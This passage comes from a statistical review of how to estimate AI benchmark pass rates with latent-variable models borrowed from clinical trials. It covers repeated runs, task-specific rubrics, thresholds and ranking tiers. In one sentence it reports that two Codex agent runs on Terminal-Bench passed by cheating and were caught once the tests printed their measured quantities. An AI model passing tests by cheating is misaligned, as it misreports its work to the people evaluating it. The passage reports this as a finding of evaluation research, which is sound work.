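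Fitting the paired version is also harder. With four ordinal components, the two outputs on a task have eight correlated latent scores, so each likelihood term is the probability that these scores fall in a box with up to 256 corners. With all 23 configurations, each task would have 92 latent scores. Modelling the task effects explicitly avoids this problem, because the outputs are independent of one another once those effects are known. A Bayesian sampler like the one Cherlin and Wason used for basket trials can estimate the task effects along with the other parameters. McMenamin and colleagues say that their method would need a similar extension, with latent variables in the equations for the means, to handle patients with several follow-up visits.

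### Running the same task again

An AI model can attempt a task many times from the same starting point. Patients can't, as Wang points out, because nobody can undo a treatment. A trial therefore cannot tell whether a patient responded because the drug suits them or because they had a good month. Repeated runs allow a benchmark to make this distinction, by splitting the error into two parts:

$Y^*_{imjk} = \mu_{mk} + u_{ik} + v_{imk} + e_{imjk}$,

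where $j$ numbers the runs, $v$ is how well the task suits this particular AI model, and $e$ is what changes from one run to the next. With $K$ runs per task, the variance of the difference between two AI models is

$\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_v^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}\right)$.

Suppose the task accounts for 60% of the variance, the fit between task and AI model for 10%, and the run for 30%. One run per task gives $0.8s^2/n$, as before, and five runs give $0.32s^2/n$. More runs per task cannot bring it below $0.2s^2/n$.

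Miller proposed this kind of split for language models in a 2024 paper on error bars, and Wang measured it. In comparisons between AI models, run-to-run variation was usually larger than the variation remaining between questions, so averaging runs helped a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical AI models had to be about 11 points to count as significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

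Other benchmarks report that rerunning tasks adds little variance. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which ran each of 1,000 language-teaching tasks three times, differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the variance. These percentages are for a single AI model's score, which reflects all the variation in task difficulty. They are not directly comparable with Wang's figures, which are for differences between AI models, because most of that variation cancels out when models are compared on the same tasks.

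Comparing only total scores can also make reruns look more stable than they are. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well AI models operate particle-physics software, reports results for ten models, each run five times on 28 tasks. Each model's average score had a standard deviation of only 0.013 between runs, yet 49 of the 280 model-task pairs changed between pass and fail at least once. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), shifts affecting a whole rerun explained about 1% of the variance, while roughly a quarter remained unexplained after allowing for the benchmark, the question, the system and how well the system suited the question. Much of that quarter is probably run-to-run variation on single questions, which averages out in the total.

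Analysts can make two mistakes with repeated runs. The first is to treat each run of a task as if it were another patient in a trial. Five runs of 77 tasks give 385 outputs, and if these were independent, the standard error of a 50% pass rate would be 2.5 percentage points. With the variance shares above, it is 4.4 points, because the 385 outputs provide only as much information as about 130 separate tasks.

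Averaging the scores from several runs before applying the threshold changes the estimand. If single outputs pass 80% of the time, the average of five runs passes 83% of the time with these variance shares, because averaging reduces the run-to-run variation that makes some single outputs fail. A user who delegates a task once receives a single output, so the pass rate must include the full run-to-run variance, however precisely the analyst has estimated the means.

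The judge adds another source of variation. When Huang and colleagues had their judge score the same 77 outputs five times, the average score stayed between 85.5% and 86.3%. Rescoring one set of outputs after 30 days had a larger effect, lowering the average from 69% to 61%, because the judge checks claims against live web pages. On a benchmark like this, score differences between runs made a month apart reflect changes in the web as well as in the agent's behaviour.

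### Rubrics written for one task

The lupus model works because every patient is assessed on the same four components. The correlation between SLEDAI and BILAG means the same thing for all patients, so each patient's data help estimate it.

Some AI evaluations have this structure. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations scored on the same six components. Accuracy is a yes/no check, and satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity are ordinal. The clinical model could handle these five with almost no changes. The sixth, response length, has unordered categories. A latent score running from too short to too long could still represent it, but acceptable answers would lie between two cut-points instead of beyond one. Rao and Callison-Burch found no earlier benchmark that combined binary, ordinal and unordered components in one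 rubric with reference labels for each sample. They deliberately left continuous components out of their software, preferring a limited set of clearly described options.

Rubrics for open-ended work usually differ from task to task. In EverydayBench, a component of one task might concern the rent calculation for a studio apartment, and a component of another might concern a list of conferences. Components with the same number in different tasks share only their position in the rubric, so a correlation between "component 1" and "component 2" has no meaning across tasks. Weights also differ, and so do cut-points, since a 3 may be easy to earn on one component and hard on another.

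Giving every task its own parameters is not realistic. The 77 tasks have about 330 components. Four cut-points per component and six correlations for a typical task make nearly 1,800 parameters. The benchmark has about 7,600 ratings, but only 23 for any one component, each from a different configuration. If none of those 23 ratings is a 2, the data cannot separate the cut-points on either side of 2.

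One solution is to treat the components as a random sample of possible components. The cut-points then come from a common distribution, and a single correlation applies to every pair of components within an output. Cherlin and Wason share information between diseases in much the same way, but their case is easier because every subtrial has the same two components. Even so, their sampler failed to converge until they put a lower limit on how much the subtrials could vary.

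Another is to model the overall score and leave the components out. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, do this for 820 problems, 528 of which have their own rubrics, typically with six criteria. They convert the score $p$ to a log-odds scale, after moving it slightly away from 0 and 1, and fit

$y = a_j(\theta_i - b_j) + \gamma_k + \varepsilon$,

where $\theta_i$ is the ability of AI model $i$, $b_j$ is the difficulty of problem $j$, $a_j$ is how sharply the problem separates strong AI models from weak ones, and $\gamma_k$ is the leniency of judge $k$. The error is normal. This needs two parameters per problem however many criteria the rubric has.

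Patel and colleagues aim to measure ability, and their model would need two changes to estimate a pass rate. They average five runs before fitting, so an analyst would have to use the single runs to recover the full variance. A pass rule with a minimum for each component would also require separate information on each component, because an average of 85% does not show whether one of them scored a 2. Ability and pass rate can also rank AI models differently. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scored AI models on 123 financial research tasks, each with its own rubric. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 87.6%, but GPT-5.6 Sol passed the most tasks under the strict pass rule, 71.5%.

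A compromise is to group the criteria into categories that every task shares. FinFIRST has three: finding the raw information, verifying sources, and computing the answer. An analyst could treat the three category scores as fixed components and estimate one covariance matrix for the whole benchmark. But the number and values of a category's possible scores may vary between tasks. For example, in a task about Meta's advertising revenue, source verification has two criteria worth 10 points each, so if each criterion is all or nothing, the category score can only be 0, 50% or 100%.

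### When one component can make up for another

In the lupus trial, each component has its own limit, so the passing scores form a box. Under the EverydayBench rule, whether a 4 is good enough depends on the other ratings, so the passing scores don't form a single box. Adding up the probabilities of the 31 passing combinations still works for four equally weighted ratings, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more components, and which ones pass depends on the weights.

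Simulation avoids the list altogether:

1. Draw a set of latent scores from the fitted normal distribution.
2. Convert each latent score to a rating with the fitted cut-points.
3. Apply the pass rule, using that task's weights.
4. Repeat 100,000 times and calculate the share that pass.

With this many draws, the simulation error is about 0.16 points, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty from having 77 tasks. The analyst gets an interval by repeating the procedure for many plausible sets of parameter values. Using the same random draws for both AI models in a comparison cancels much of the remaining noise. To add a gate, the analyst multiplies the result by the probability that an output passes it.

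The shape of the region also determines how much the correlations matter. The table compares the EverydayBench rule with a rule that requires at least a 4 on every component. Both rules are applied to four equally weighted components, each with the rating shares from the clarity example (40% fives, 40% fours, 15% threes and 5% lower).

| Correlation between components | At least 4 on every component | Average of 4.25, none below 3 |
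|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 57% |
| 1 | 80% | 40% |

When every component must reach a 4, correlation raises the pass rate, as in the earlier example with four criteria. Under the average rule, correlation makes little difference until it is very strong. At a correlation of 1, every output has four identical ratings, and the 40% of outputs rated 4 on every component fail because they have no 5 to raise the average. So for a rule like this one, a moderate error in the correlation matters less than in the lupus trial. Errors in the cut-points between 4 and 5 matter more, since the number of 5s usually decides whether an output passes.

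### Rubrics with only yes/no checks

Many recent rubrics contain no ratings. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria in total. Each task has its own 10 to 30 criteria, each judged true or false and weighted from −10 for a severe error to 10 for an essential point.

A rubric like this has no continuous component for the latent-variable model to recover. With two checks, the fitted pass rate is the same as the count, as explained earlier. With more checks, the model is more precise than the count, but only because it assumes more. The results of 16 checks can combine in 65,536 ways, which leaves 65,535 free probabilities, and the normal model describes them all with 16 rates and 120 correlations. It assumes that the pairwise correlations determine how often any larger group of checks fails together. PRBench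 has too little data to test this assumption well, because evaluating 20 AI models three times each gives at most 60 sets of verdicts for a task.

The weighted total is more promising because a sum over 16 weighted checks can take many values. If the pass rule is a threshold on the total, the distance from the threshold is informative, much as it would be for a continuous score. PRBench reports average scores and has no pass mark, so a user would have to choose one.

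Treating each check as a separate patient to increase the sample size is also a mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether showing a judge five worked examples improved its grading of chemistry answers. Of 819 decisions, 54 became correct and 32 became wrong. McNemar's test on those 86 changes would give a p-value of about 0.02. But the decisions came from only about 120 answers, with six to eight decisions each, and decisions about the same answer are not independent. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore reported the improvement without a significance test.

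### Tasks that somebody chose

Trial patients are rarely a random sample of everyone with the disease, just as benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample of all the tasks of interest. Random assignment of the drug justifies the comparison in a trial. A benchmark doesn't need random assignment because every AI model attempts every task, but anyone reporting a pass rate still has to specify which tasks it refers to.

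*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. If only these 77 tasks matter, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the interval should reflect only run-to-run variation. Estimating that variation requires repeated runs or a statistical model that can substitute for them. If the tasks represent a wider population, the interval must also include differences between tasks, so it will be wider. NIST found that some AI models differed significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. The clinical model always gives the wider interval because it treats patients as a sample.

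Tasks from the same source are less informative than the same number of unrelated tasks. If each source supplies $V$ tasks, and the results of two tasks from one source have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by the design effect

$1 + (V-1)\rho$.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how drawing problems from fewer sources affects the precision of a score. It used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many versions with different details. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, which takes programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical correlation between tasks from the same repository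 was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

These figures are for one AI model's score. In a paired comparison, the part of the source effect that both AI models share cancels, leaving only the difference in how well they suit each source. A latent-variable model can represent this with one more random term per source, but estimating it requires a reasonable number of sources. When Qiu resampled whole repositories to calculate intervals, coverage fell to 53% with two repositories and to zero with one. Widening the ordinary intervals using a correlation estimated from earlier AI models' results brought coverage back to about 95%.

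Not every grouping of items adds uncertainty. EverydayBench covers eight domains, and scores may differ between them, but those differences add no uncertainty if another edition would have the same mix of domains. Qiu shows this with the subjects and difficulty levels of MATH-500. The design-effect formula fitted well when the mix varied from sample to sample, but the added uncertainty disappeared once the mix was fixed.

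Small samples are a further difficulty because the delta method, like the usual interval for a proportion, relies on estimates being nearly normal in large samples. *Position* (Bowyer et al., 2025) argues against intervals based on this approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Bootstrapping is not a safe substitute, since Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were almost always overconfident below 100 items, and that for paired pass/fail results none reached 95% coverage even at 100. An analyst who fits a latent-variable model to 77 tasks should therefore simulate benchmarks of that size and check the coverage before trusting the narrower interval.

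### When the clinical model fits as it stands

An analyst can use the lupus model on a benchmark without changing it if all of these conditions hold:

- Every task has the same components, with the same meanings and cut-points.
- At least one driving component is continuous.
- An output passes only if each component reaches its own limit.
- Each AI model produces one output per task.
- The analysis concerns a single AI model, or AI models that attempted different tasks.
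- The tasks come from separate sources and stand for a wider population.
- There are at least a few hundred tasks.
- The errors of the observed and latent scores are close to jointly normal.

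## AI benchmark runs scored again without the threshold

Few benchmarks meet all of these conditions, and researchers have mostly used a simpler method than a joint model. They score one set of runs twice, once as pass or fail and once on a finer scale, and check which scoring separates the AI models better. This comparison can show whether a threshold discards usable information, but not how much more precisely the pass rate could be estimated, because the finer score usually measures something else.

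Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) make the broadest comparison in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. They rescored published runs from several benchmarks whose tasks produce a quantity, such as a contest score or a program's running time.

### Sorting models into tiers

Dong and colleagues count how many tiers a benchmark's ten best models form. A tier is a group of models that the benchmark cannot distinguish. They go down the ranking from the top and start a new tier at each model that is significantly worse than the leader of the current one.

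The leader is whichever model happened to score highest, so it has probably been a little lucky, and an ordinary test against it would find too many differences. Dong and colleagues therefore test all 45 pairs together:

1. For each pair, divide the average difference in score across tasks by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the model names at random within each task, as if all the models were equally good, and record the largest value any pair reaches. Repeat many times.
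3. Call a real pair different if its value is higher than the largest value in 95% of the shuffles.
4. Set those pairs aside and test the rest again. The bar is now lower, because fewer pairs compete for the largest value.

In simulations with ten equally good models, this procedure wrongly split them 3% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple tests, did so 11% to 24% of the time when applied only to the comparisons made on the way down the ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, the test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 6.3 points, so two models in the same tier may still differ by less than that.

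### Credit above and below the reference

ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a better solution always earns a higher score. Its top ten models form three tiers by contest score. When Dong and colleagues graded the same runs pass/fail against the median human contestant, all ten fell into one tier. Five of them passed 39 of the 40 contests.

The contest score separates the leading models because it measures how far they exceed the median human, which the pass rate leaves out by design. Estimating the pass rate more precisely would not have helped much, since these models' pass rates are probably very close.

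To compare benchmarks, Dong and colleagues put each measured quantity $J$ on a common scale:

$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \dfrac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$.

A run at the baseline $J_{\text{base}}$ scores 0 and a run at the reference $J_{\text{ref}}$ scores 1. If an expert made a program four times as fast, a model that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5 and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. Invalid runs score 0. For quantities without a natural zero, such as the accuracy measures in Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, the score uses the same formula without the logarithms.

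The table gives the number of tiers under each kind of scoring. The figure in brackets is the gap, in standard errors, between the first and fifth models, calculated from an index that Dong and colleagues report. "Capped" means partial credit up to the reference and no extra credit for exceeding it.

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Pass/fail | Capped | Graded, with credit above the reference | Official continuous score |
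|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 48% | 1 (0) | 1 (0.7) | 3 (4.7) | 3 (4.1) |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real code) | 36% | 4 (6.9) | 5 (10) | 4 (9) | 1 (1) |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | 71% | 2 (2.4) | 2 (1.3) | 3 (2.6) | 2 (2.9) |
| METR's software tasks | 4% | 3 (3.1) | 3 (2.9) | – | – |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle competitions) | 11% | 4 (4.5) | 3 (2.4) | 3 (1.7) | – |

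ALE-Bench is the only benchmark where giving credit above the reference clearly worked. When Dong and colleagues resampled the 40 problems, pass/fail grading produced one tier every time. The graded score produced at least two tiers in 99.6% of the resamples, though its third tier is less certain.

Partial credit below the reference did not help rank the best models on ALE-Bench, because they almost always reach the reference and so get full marks. On SWE-fficiency, where most runs fall short of the expert, partial credit gave the most fine-grained ranking of any scoring method. The information that helps tell models apart is on whichever side of the threshold the runs are spread out.

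On MLE-bench, the graded score ranks the top ten less clearly than medals do. Medals separate them into four tiers and the graded score into three. The gap between first and fifth is 4.5 standard errors with medals and 1.7 with the graded score. Kaggle results have heavy tails, so a few extreme values make the average graded score noisy even with scores capped at 3. The threshold helps here because a medal counts the same however extreme the result behind it.

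SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, yet it produced the worst ranking of the four. The score is a harmonic mean, so it depends mostly on the few tasks where a model did worst. For example, the harmonic mean of nine results of 1 and one of 0.01 is 0.09, while the ordinary average is 0.90.

The choice of scale also mattered on ALE-Bench. With a linear score, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of the total, because contest scores on one problem ranged over four orders of magnitude. With a logarithmic score, the top 5% accounted for 11%.

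### Raising the bar or adding more bars

A benchmark's designers could also respond to a tie by making the pass mark stricter. Dong and colleagues tested this on 46 ALE-Bench models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later:

| Scoring | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models scoring zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
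| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Linear score | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Logarithmic score, limited to 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A pass mark set at the contest winner's level separates some of the newest models, but almost all the older ones fail every task. Even when each task had its own pass mark, set so that half the earlier models passed, the top ten later models were all in one tier.

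Six pass marks per task, which divide the results into seven ordered categories, gave as many tiers as the continuous score. This result fits the theory for ordinal scales and is encouraging for benchmarks whose 1-to-5 ratings are well spread out. However, the evidence comes from a single benchmark, and some of the release dates are estimates.

### Quantities that tests compute and discard

Most pass/fail benchmarks have no finer score to recover. Dong and colleagues read the tests for all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a command line. In 18 of the tasks, the test computes a quantity, compares it with a threshold and then discards the quantity. In one task, the agent must speed up a database query, and the test times the query but records only whether it was fast enough. Samples of 20 to 30 tasks from each of three other benchmarks contained no such tests.

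They changed 13 of the 18 tests to print the quantity, without changing the pass rule, and ran four models three times on each task. The models often differed greatly on tasks they all passed. On a portfolio-optimisation task, Claude Opus 5's typical program was 10.9 times as fast as the original, while those of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 1.3 times as fast.

The evidence that graded scores give a better overall ranking is weaker. Pass/fail results separated three of the six pairs of models, all involving GPT-5.3 Codex, which did worst. Graded scores also separated Opus 5 from Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.031), but that difference was no longer significant when Dong and colleagues looked only at passing runs. With three runs per task, the result for this pair is borderline.

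An analyst could use the measured quantities and their known cut-offs to estimate how often each model would pass. Dong and colleagues used the quantities to compare the models' performance, so their re-run does not test that calculation.

The verdicts can also be wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the typical agent's passing solutions, while neighbouring agents on the leaderboard usually differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. A narrower interval around the original pass rate would not remove that error. But printing the quantity can help detect some errors. Two Codex runs in the Terminal-Bench experiment had passed by cheating, and both stood out in the printed results.

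### Fewer runs for a different question

Robotics provides the clearest measurement of how many runs a finer score can save. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a robot's control program, called policies, on ten household and workshop tasks. Evaluators had marked each attempt as a success or failure and also scored it by the share of subtasks completed, which had six to eight possible values.

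Their test examines the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The evidence starts at 1. After each pair of attempts, one by each policy, the test multiplies it by

$1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)$,

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a weight that the test sets from earlier attempts. It declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy is no better on average, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as the attempts are independent.

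When both policies succeed or both fail, success/failure scores add no evidence, but partial credit often distinguishes the attempts. In the four simulated tasks where the tests reached a decision, partial credit needed 198 attempts, compared with 880 for the best available test of success and failure. The fifth simulated task used all 400 allowed attempts under either scoring, so the reduction across all five tasks was 53%. On real robots, partial credit reduced the number of attempts by 24%, from 376 to 286, and the test also reached a decision on two tasks that success/failure scores left undecided.

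This test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It needs fewer runs because it compares average progress, not because it estimates the success rate more precisely. Average progress can favour a different policy than the success rate does. For example, a policy that always completes 80% of a task, and so never succeeds, would beat one that finishes half the time and otherwise achieves nothing.

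In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) benchmarked three AI agents on 70 management-consulting research tasks. Each report went through about 15 yes/no checks and received five expert ratings from 0 to 3. To be accepted, a report had to pass at least 80% of the checks and average at least 2.5 on the ratings, with no zeros.

OpenAI's o3-deep-research had 11 reports accepted, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nine each. None of these differences was close to significant. Asthana and colleagues also calculated a score out of 100, which gave the checks and ratings equal weight and was set to zero if any rating was zero. On this score, o3 averaged 61.4, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5, and the difference between o3 and Claude was significant (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple tests).

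About half of that 23-point gap comes from the rule about zeros. Without that rule, o3 leads Claude by 11 points. The rule affected 29 of Claude's reports and seven of o3's. The continuous score therefore shows that Claude's rejected reports were much worse than o3's, but it is weak evidence about which agent produces acceptable reports more often. A latent-variable model could estimate the acceptance rates from the same ratings, but it would have to assume a relationship between how often an agent produces very bad reports and how often it produces very good ones.

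### Moving the threshold

If pass rates and average scores ranked models identically, the difference between the two questions would matter less. Huang and colleagues checked this for the 19 configurations on EverydayBench's main leaderboard by changing the overall score required to pass:

| Score required | Share of all runs that pass | Rank correlation with mean score | Rank correlation with pass rate at 85% |
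|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 85% (official) | 31.7% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The pass rate depends heavily on the threshold. About a quarter of all runs score between 80% and 90%, so raising the threshold by one point within that range lowers the pass rate by 2 to 3 percentage points. A slightly more lenient judge would raise the pass rate by a similar amount. The floor of 3 on each component matters much less, since only five more of the 1,463 runs would pass without it.

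The ranking is more stable, but the configurations' pass rates range from 9% to 55%, so many pairs are far apart under any rule. Close competitors can change places. Both models in this example ran in OpenAI's Codex at high effort:

| Score required | Tasks passed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks passed by GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 48 | 48 |
| 80% | 39 | 45 |
| 85% | 33 | 30 |
| 90% | 23 | 15 |

With 77 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are more spread out, and a model in which the two configurations differ only in their average could not reproduce the pattern.

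GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code software is a more extreme case, ranking eighth by pass rate and seventeenth by mean score. It would still tie for tenth with a pass mark of 75%, so its low mean must come from runs that failed badly. One possible reason is the file-format gate. A run that fails it scores zero, which lowers the mean much more than a narrow failure does but counts the same in the pass rate.

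Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, ran a similar check on 14 models. Their strictest measure is the share of tasks on which a model scores at least 0.75 in all three of its runs. They compared the ranking at other thresholds with the official one using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models change order:

| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
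|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Fourteen models form 91 pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.93 means about three pairs change order, and 0.74 means about twelve. The leader also depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the most tasks in all three runs (70.4%, against 67.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6), but Sonnet had the higher average score (81.4% against 80.4%).

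The completion score needed to pass can also change while the overall threshold stays the same. The Claw-Eval score gives 80% of the weight to completing the task and 20% to recovering from artificial errors, and a safety violation sets the whole score to zero. The main experiments contained no artificial errors, so every safe run received the 20% automatically. A safe run therefore needed a completion score of 0.69 to reach the threshold of 0.75, since $0.8 \times 0.6875 + 0.2 = 0.75$. With equal weights, it would need 0.50. When Ye and colleagues tried equal weights, the correlation with the official ranking was 0.78 for the measure that requires passing all three runs and 0.93 for the average score. A model of the components has to account for the score each one needs for a pass.

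### Rubric scores and verified answers

A finer score can improve an estimate of the pass rate only if it carries information about passing. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured the connection between such a score and passing. Their agents analyse raw data on where genes are active in a tissue and must reach a specific scientific conclusion. A program checks the final answer, and four AI judges separately score the agent's work against a rubric of important steps, such as choosing the right comparison.

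Of 792 runs scored this way, only 47 passed. Passing runs averaged 72% on the rubric and failing runs 46%. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another, but the correlation between a run's rubric score and whether it passed was only 0.24.

Diks and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.36 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57) between rubric scores and what they call the replicate pass rate. This pass rate probably includes credit for partly correct answers, because it was above zero for 275 runs. The 47 full passes could account for at most 141 of those, even if each pass fell in a different group of three attempts. The figure of 0.24 is therefore the better guide to full passes.

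That figure is low partly because passes are rare. Even if a normally distributed score completely determined which 6% of runs passed, its correlation with the yes/no result would be only 0.50. On the latent scale, 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, a moderate relationship. Rubric scores would still save few of the runs that need verified answers. Using rubric scores from any number of additional runs without verified answers to make a simple linear correction to the estimated pass rate would reduce its variance by at most $0.24^2$, or about 6%.

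The rubric also favours some models. After allowing for the task and the correctness of the answer, models' average rubric scores ranged from 27 points below expectation to 12 points above it. GPT-5.4 averaged about 63% on the rubric and passed 4 of 72 runs in the Pi agent software, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 46.5% and passed 8. An analyst who assumed that rubric scores predict passing equally well for every model could therefore overestimate GPT-5.4's pass rate and underestimate Gemini's.

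## Ordinal latent-variable models already used in AI evaluation

Researchers already fit threshold models to ordinal data from AI evaluations, though usually to one scale at a time. These models are most attractive when hardly anyone passes, because a count of passes then contains very little information. For example, very few participants passed in a large trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

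### A trial that few participants completed

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025 (77 people). Participants worked on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. The primary outcome was a composite, which participants passed only if they completed all three core tasks.

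Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) met the rule. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gave P = 0.759. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing the completion rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

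Correlation between components can substantially change the share of people who complete all of them. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 53%, 58.5% and 42% of people without AI would complete the three core tasks. Those rates multiply to 13%, but an assumed correlation of 0.40 between two of the tasks raised the expected share completing all three to 18.8%. In the trial, the rates were 55%, 18% and 12%, which multiply to 1.2%, yet 6.6% of the group completed all three. Part of this difference arose because participants had to complete one core task before they could attempt another. Accounting for that raises the product only to 2.2%, so people who completed those two tasks must also have been more likely to complete the third.

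To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into five to seven steps each and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. They then fitted a separate ordinal regression to each task, with one odds ratio for how much AI increased the odds of getting further. The posterior probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps.

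Unlike the primary outcome, this post hoc analysis by Hong and colleagues measures how far participants got. Participants reached the first step by reporting that they had started, so an AI system that encouraged people to start without helping them finish would improve this result. The four probabilities are not independent confirmations, because they all come from the same 153 people.

The regression assumes proportional odds, meaning that the odds ratio is the same at every step. On one core task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, which 12 of 77 people completed with AI and 14 of 76 without. An odds ratio above 1 implies a higher completion rate with AI, but the observed rate on this task was slightly lower. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to treat the ordinal result as evidence about completion.

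Hong and colleagues also re-estimated the composite outcome itself, using a logistic model of success and failure on all five tasks. In outline, the log-odds that participant $i$ completes task $t$ are

$a_t + b_t T_i + u_i$,

where $a_t$ reflects how easy the task is, $T_i$ is 1 for people with AI, $b_t$ is the effect of AI on that task and $u_i$ is the participant's general skill. Skill makes success on different tasks correlated. The effects $b_t$ come from a common distribution, so the tasks share information in the same way as the diseases in a basket trial. Models with a skill term predicted held-out results much better than models without one.

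The fitted model gave a ratio of completion rates of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On a logarithmic scale, this interval is about half as wide as the interval from counting completions. The estimate is also above 1, while the one from counting was below 1. Because there were only nine completions, the model's estimate depends mostly on results from the separate tasks, and the AI group did better on two of the three core tasks (69% against 55%, and 18% against 12%).

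This analysis comes closer to the joint model than any other in the trial, because it estimates the probability of meeting a composite pass rule from the components. However, it is post hoc, and its extra precision depends on two assumptions. The first is that skill is the only link between tasks, although one task was a prerequisite for another. The second is that the effects of AI on different tasks, including the two that do not count towards the composite, are similar enough for the model to pull their estimates towards each other.

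### The ordered logit as a threshold model

The regression for the furthest step is an ordered logit, also known as a proportional-odds or cumulative logit model. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, uses one in software from the UK AI Security Institute that decides, while an evaluation is running, when further attempts are no longer worth their cost. Suppose an AI model attempts each task several times and a judge gives each attempt a rating from 0 to $K-1$. Let $f_{ik}$ be the number of attempts at task $i$ that receive rating $k$. Apart from a constant, the likelihood is

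$L = \prod_i \int \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[\Lambda(c_k - \mu - \sigma z) - \Lambda(c_{k-1} - \mu - \sigma z)\right]^{f_{ik}} \phi(z)\, dz$,

where $\Lambda(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, $\mu$ is the AI model's average on the latent scale, and $\sigma$ is how much tasks differ in difficulty. The cut-points $c_0, c_1, \ldots$ increase, with minus infinity below the first and plus infinity above the last.

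To see that this is a threshold model, give each attempt $j$ a latent score

$Y^*_{ij} = \mu + \sigma z_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$,

and let the attempt receive rating $k$ if this score lies between $c_{k-1}$ and $c_k$. If the error $\varepsilon$ follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability that $Y^*$ is below $c_k$ is $\Lambda(c_k - \mu - \sigma z_i)$. Subtracting the same expression for $c_{k-1}$ gives the term in square brackets. Integrating over $z$ averages over the possible difficulties of a task. Replacing $\Lambda$ with the normal curve $\Phi$ gives the equation for the BILAG grade in the lupus model, with a task effect in place of the drug effect.

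Pilditch fixes the latent scale much as McMenamin and colleagues do. The first cut-point is 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.81, that of the standard logistic distribution, instead of 1.

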